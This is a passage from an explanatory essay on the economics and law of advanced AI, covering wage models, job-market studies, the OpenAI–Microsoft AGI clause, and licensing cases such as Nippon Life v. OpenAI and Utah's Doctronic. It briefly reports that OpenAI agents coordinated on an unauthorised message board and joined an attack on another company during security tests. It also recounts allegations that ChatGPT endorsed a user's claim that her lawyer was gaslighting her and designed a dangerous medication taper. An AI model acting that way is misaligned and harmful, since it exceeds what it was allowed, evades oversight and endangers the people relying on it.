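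At that point, a worker is worth the computing power he or she saves. If a machine can do an hour of a nurse's work for $30, a hospital will not pay a nurse more than $30 an hour. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because the computing power has other uses. Restrepo even expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI, but he expects them to stop rising with the economy.

People's share of total income therefore shrinks towards zero. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing power. If computers supply another 100, people earn half of the total. If computers supply 9,900, people earn 1%, even though nobody's wage has fallen.

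This result is about the very long run. Restrepo cites estimates that one human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity. Machines may need much less computing power than a brain to do most jobs, so the ratio isn't a forecast, but it shows that labour's share need not collapse as soon as somebody builds AGI.

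Restrepo's model requires AI to be completely general, but not to have a mind. A single bottleneck task that only people could do would keep their work scarce and valuable. He doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if a machine worked as well as the best therapists and was always available. Where people do prefer a human, he assumes that the machine can make up for it with extra computing power. That may not satisfy a patient who wants to talk to somebody who has also lost a parent.

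### Competence and coordination

Most valuable work takes place in organisations, so a machine also has to work well with people or other machines. Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind argue that this is why rapid progress on tests has changed the economy so little. Their companion essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), argues that the largest changes depend on whether AI crosses thresholds in both competence and coordination.

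Competence is how well workers do the tasks themselves. Coordination is how well they keep doing them as the team grows. A larger team can divide its work more finely, but its members spend more time in meetings and misunderstand each other more often. In the paper's worked example, the most productive size for a firm is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

With a coordination score of 0.75, the best firm size is six workers. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because each added worker makes the others more productive. People never reach 1 in the model, because their attention is limited and they lose information whenever they hand work over. Copies of an AI model might reach it, because they can pass on an entire record of their work. One giant AI firm could then produce more cheaply than any number of smaller ones.

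The example has six coders who can barely write, six writers who can barely code, and two coordinators who are poor at both but help everyone work together. Teams of coders and writers do far better than either group alone. Imas and colleagues then add AI that firms can copy freely for the price of the computing power. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives the resulting wages:

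| AI in the example | Coders and writers earn | Coordinators earn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| As good as the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at coding and writing, but no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the middle row, all 14 people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall by 30%, even though the AI is much less productive than they are. By the paper's formula, each copy in an AI firm makes about 5 units, compared with 13 for each member of a human team. But a copy costs 1 to run, so an AI firm can make a unit for about 0.20 when the market price is 0.30. More AI firms enter until the price falls to about 0.20, and the human teams earn about a third less for the same output.

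In a post about the work, Imas predicted that AI would probably affect wages first, and only later the number of jobs and the size of firms. The example produces that order partly because its wages adjust immediately to prices. Real employers rarely cut current employees' salaries, and may find it easier to stop hiring. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

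Current AI agents are poor at working together. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents made step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. According to 新智元, output in such teams grows roughly with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten agents would produce only three to five times as much as one. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines a catalogue of failures from 1,642 runs and finds that nearly all fit the standard problems of organising people.

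Agents can cooperate on a large scale, though not always as their owners want. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board during security tests in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Employers need agents that can divide up an assigned task and stick to it.

### What has happened to jobs so far

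The best-known evidence from the United States shows employment falling before pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment fell by 13% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

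The study compared workers within the same firms, so the result isn't simply due to exposed workers being at struggling companies. But the comparison can't rule out other causes specific to junior jobs in these occupations, such as companies hiring too many young programmers during the pandemic. The decline also began when few companies had reorganised their work around AI. The study is good evidence of a decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but weaker evidence that AI caused all of it.

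Imas's prediction fits freelancers better. After ChatGPT's release, writers' earnings on Upwork fell by a larger percentage than the number of jobs they got, and a subtitle translator had his rate cut by 70%. Freelancers agree a price for each job, so clients can lower pay at once, whereas an employer with salaried staff may find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut pay. The same technology can therefore lower pay for freelancers and reduce hiring for salaried jobs.

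In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1%.

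The Danish study has an advantage over the American one because Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used AI, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to infer exposure from people's occupations. The Danish study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not quickly change what the average exposed worker earned. But it covers a period before agents could carry out long tasks, so it can't show what the systems of late 2026 are doing.

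A more recent and much larger estimate comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

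The size of such a gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. For a sector that starts with 50 million jobs, assuming 1.5% growth a year instead of 1% raises the expected number of jobs after six years by about 1.6 million, more than the whole gap in the report. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain some of the shortfall. The figures show that white-collar hiring has been weak, but not how much of the weakness comes from AI.

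Layoff announcements appear to solve this problem because companies state the cause themselves. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month nationwide. Goldman also estimated that construction connected with data centres had 319,000 jobs above its trend.

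The count of layoffs could be too high or too low. An executive whose company is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, and another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also leaves out unfilled vacancies and freelancers who lose clients, where the other studies suggest the effects are largest.

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because researchers can measure both the work people do and the output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The weak-link model would predict this gap if people still had to review the code, test it and decide what to build. The study is more direct evidence about output than the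 employment figures, but it doesn't show how many programmers companies will need.

Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases. Some of the new programs may not have been very good, and people have limited time to try new software. A machine that could do every step of a developer's job would remove the bottlenecks in making programs, but most of those programs might still have no users.

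## Where the label itself has economic consequences

Wages, finished projects and downloads depend on what a system can do, but some payments and legal rights also depend on what people call it. The label itself has economic consequences if changing it would alter a payment or someone's rights while the system's abilities, price and error rate stayed the same. This was true for several years under the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

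### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Futurism, some Microsoft executives had always thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company agreed to it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI.

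OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most valuable work, which leaves much room for legal dispute. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the test seemed to put AGI many years away.

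The profit test was less objective than it looks. It required the *ability* to generate the money, so OpenAI could have relied on a forecast. The result also depended on competition, because the same model might make $100 billion if its owner were the only seller and nothing if five rivals gave away similar models.

The companies changed the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026:

| What Microsoft gets | October 2025 | April 2026 |
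|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until a panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |
| Cloud business | Developers' access to the models only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

The first set of terms, published by OpenAI (2025), required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. If OpenAI earned $50 billion in a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, a verdict on 1 January instead of 31 December would have saved OpenAI $10 billion, even with the same models and customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for not having said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

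In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue share would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. The companies replaced a disputed word with dates and a cap, which are much easier to check. When OpenAI's president welcomed the world to "the AGI era" that September, this no longer put Microsoft's payments at risk.

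### What a licence requires besides an exam

A law graduate who passes the bar exam still can't practise until a court admits her. She must usually show good character too, and once admitted she owes her clients loyalty and confidentiality. If she does badly, they can sue her and she can lose her licence.

A case in federal court in Chicago, still pending in October 2026, tests what happens when a machine does similar work without any of this. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer reminded her that she had signed away that right. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to Nippon's complaint, she showed his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She fired him and used ChatGPT to draft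 21 motions and then a new lawsuit. Nippon is suing OpenAI for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It concedes that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but objects that no state has admitted it to practise, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

OpenAI replied in May that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, but also called it a helpful tool that improves access to justice, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI wants the benefit of both claims. Searle would see no contradiction, because he thought a machine could give excellent answers without understanding them. But if "knowledge" is judged by performance, OpenAI's denial is hard to believe, since it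 advertised GPT-4's bar exam score.

Whether ChatGPT understands the law probably matters very little to the charge of unlicensed practice. Daily Journal notes that the Illinois statutes apply to a "person", and that ChatGPT can't join a bar, face discipline or sign court papers. All of that would be true even if it understood the law perfectly. Illinois also has a 1917 statute, which Nippon did not use, that bans companies from providing legal services, and an ordinary company can't avoid the ban by hiring staff who understand the law very well.

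Licensing is also partly meant to ensure competence. In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court described the state's rule as protecting litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". A competent enough machine might meet that concern, but its client would still need somebody to hold responsible.

Understanding matters more to Nippon's other claims, that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and helped Dela Torre abuse the courts. OpenAI argues that these claims require knowledge and intent, which a program that predicts words can't have. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and, Nippon alleges, monitored the conversations. Nippon also cites legal scholars who find that AI agents show behaviour the law associates with intent, such as persistence and changes of strategy. It quotes OpenAI's description of the agents that broke into Hugging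 Face in July as "hyperfocused" and as acting on what they knew. OpenAI responds that persistence isn't enough and that the question is whether the AI *desired* the outcome.

A court could avoid asking whether ChatGPT knows or intends anything. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon really has a product liability case, and that such a claim requires only that the system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone. Carmakers are similarly responsible for faulty brakes, even though brakes don't intend anything. If judges take this approach, describing ChatGPT as "knowing" things will have little effect on who pays, but the description could decide the case if they insist on knowledge or intent and look for it in the machine.

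### An AI that renews prescriptions

Utah has waived part of its medical licensing law for Doctronic, a chatbot that can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that this amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license". The licence is still very limited. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in November a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request.

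The requirement that a practitioner check each renewal determines most of the economic effect. Suppose the software costs 50 cents per renewal and the check costs $10. With the same software, a renewal costs $10.50 if the check is required and 50 cents if it isn't.

The state medical board's members asked Utah to halt the programme. Their chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months, and that a blood thinner can become dangerous for someone who has developed an ulcer. He is questioning the system's functional understanding, meaning whether it will notice that a routine case has stopped being routine. There is little evidence on this. In a study by the company's own scientists, Doctronic's diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 consultations, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription.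 The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no serious safety incidents in the first three months, but people were authorising every request, so that record can't show how safe the system would be on its own.

It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but courts have not decided whether an AI company has the same responsibility, as Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

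The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, has written a model law that would license companies to treat patients through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one when its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The law would also recognise a provider–patient relationship between the company and anyone who relied on the service. It would therefore require the AI to perform well and the company to have obligations to patients, but would not require the AI to understand medicine. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

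Other rules depend on the provider being human. The American Medical Association's policy is that AI can't hold a physician's licence (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). Seven states ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*), however well the chatbots perform. Unlike translators, therapists in those states therefore have some protection from AI competition, even if their clients would prefer a machine.

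### Trust and the price of human work

The Nippon complaint describes a woman who trusted a chatbot over her own lawyer. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a more serious case, brought in October by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

If the allegations are true, both women relied on ChatGPT far too much, but not necessarily because they thought it understood them. Dela Torre may simply have liked its answer better than her lawyer's, and people also follow bad advice from books and websites. We also can't tell from two lawsuits how common the problem is. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same advice and the same record of its accuracy, but telling only one group that the system understands their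 situation. If that group followed more of the bad advice, the label would be the cause.

Companies often try to limit their liability with warnings. OpenAI says users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a New York bill would make chatbot operators liable for some kinds of professional advice even if they had warned users that the chatbot wasn't human. Such a law would make chatbots more expensive to run without changing what they can do.

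A premium for human work would mean that buyers pay more for the same product because a person made it. Sales give only indirect evidence of such a premium. If a client replaces a $500 human translation with a $20 machine translation, the human one was worth at most $480 more to that client, including any difference in quality. Many buyers of translation and routine writing have made this kind of switch, so for them the premium must be no larger than the saving. These switches are weak evidence about therapy, portraits or wedding speeches, where the person may be part of what the customer is buying.

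Buyers could pay even a large premium for human work without having a theory about minds. Someone may pay extra for a handmade chair without thinking that the factory's machines lack understanding. To find out what buyers are paying for, a researcher would have to keep the product the same and vary what buyers are told about its maker.

### Who gets credit for a proof

Mathematicians are having a similar argument about authorship. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed, reserves authorship for humans (Quanta Magazine, *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, November 2026). OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose that AI contributed.

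The names on a proof can affect a mathematician's career, even though they don't affect whether the proof is correct. Suppose two mathematicians each write four papers with equal help from Claude. One lists Claude as a co-author, while the other thanks it in a note at the end. A hiring committee that gives extra weight to single-author papers will prefer the second mathematician, although both did the same work. Credit also matters to AI companies, because a famous theorem with Claude's or OpenAI's name on it is good advertising.

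Authorship combines credit for the ideas with responsibility for the paper. Claude may deserve credit, but it can't take responsibility in the way a person can. A company can take responsibility, but listing it as the author doesn't show which employees did the work. Checking a proof in Lean leaves fewer possible mistakes, but somebody still has to explain the proof and say whose earlier ideas it used. As with licences, people can settle who is responsible without deciding whether Claude understands the theorem.

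### Is "AGI" a fundraising term?

Hanna and Bender argue that the vagueness of "AGI" suits the people raising money. They describe it as a promise of endless abundance that also helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private capital and public spending. One of their examples is the launch of Stargate, a huge data-centre project, in January 2025. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, stood beside President Trump and said AGI was coming "very, very soon". Musser thinks the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment, though the effect of the word is hard to separate from that of the technology.

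The word "AGI" could affect a company's value. Suppose an investor thinks a company's existing business is worth $200 billion and that it has a 5% chance of building AGI, which would be worth $10 trillion. That chance adds $500 billion, or two and a half times the value of the existing business. If a speech persuades the investor that the chance is 10%, that adds another $500 billion, even though sales haven't changed and there is still no agreed definition of AGI.

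Investors can look at revenue and test the systems themselves instead of relying on the label. The history of the AGI clause supports this. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technology enough to accept a clause that some of its executives thought was arbitrary, and both companies later agreed on payments that don't depend on the term "AGI". Claims about the technology also aren't false just because the term helps companies raise money.

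Revenue can mislead investors too. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, but Prior (2026) notes in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that OpenAI still owed $6 billion of what Microsoft had billed. Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI, which had promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Sales between closely tied companies are weaker evidence of demand than sales to outside customers. Revenue also doesn't show whether the sales are profitable.

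The reply is even weaker for governments, which don't have to make a profit on what they are promised. Hanna and Bender say that hopes of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. States have kept passing AI laws. Tanner reports that 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care alone in the first seven months of 2026.
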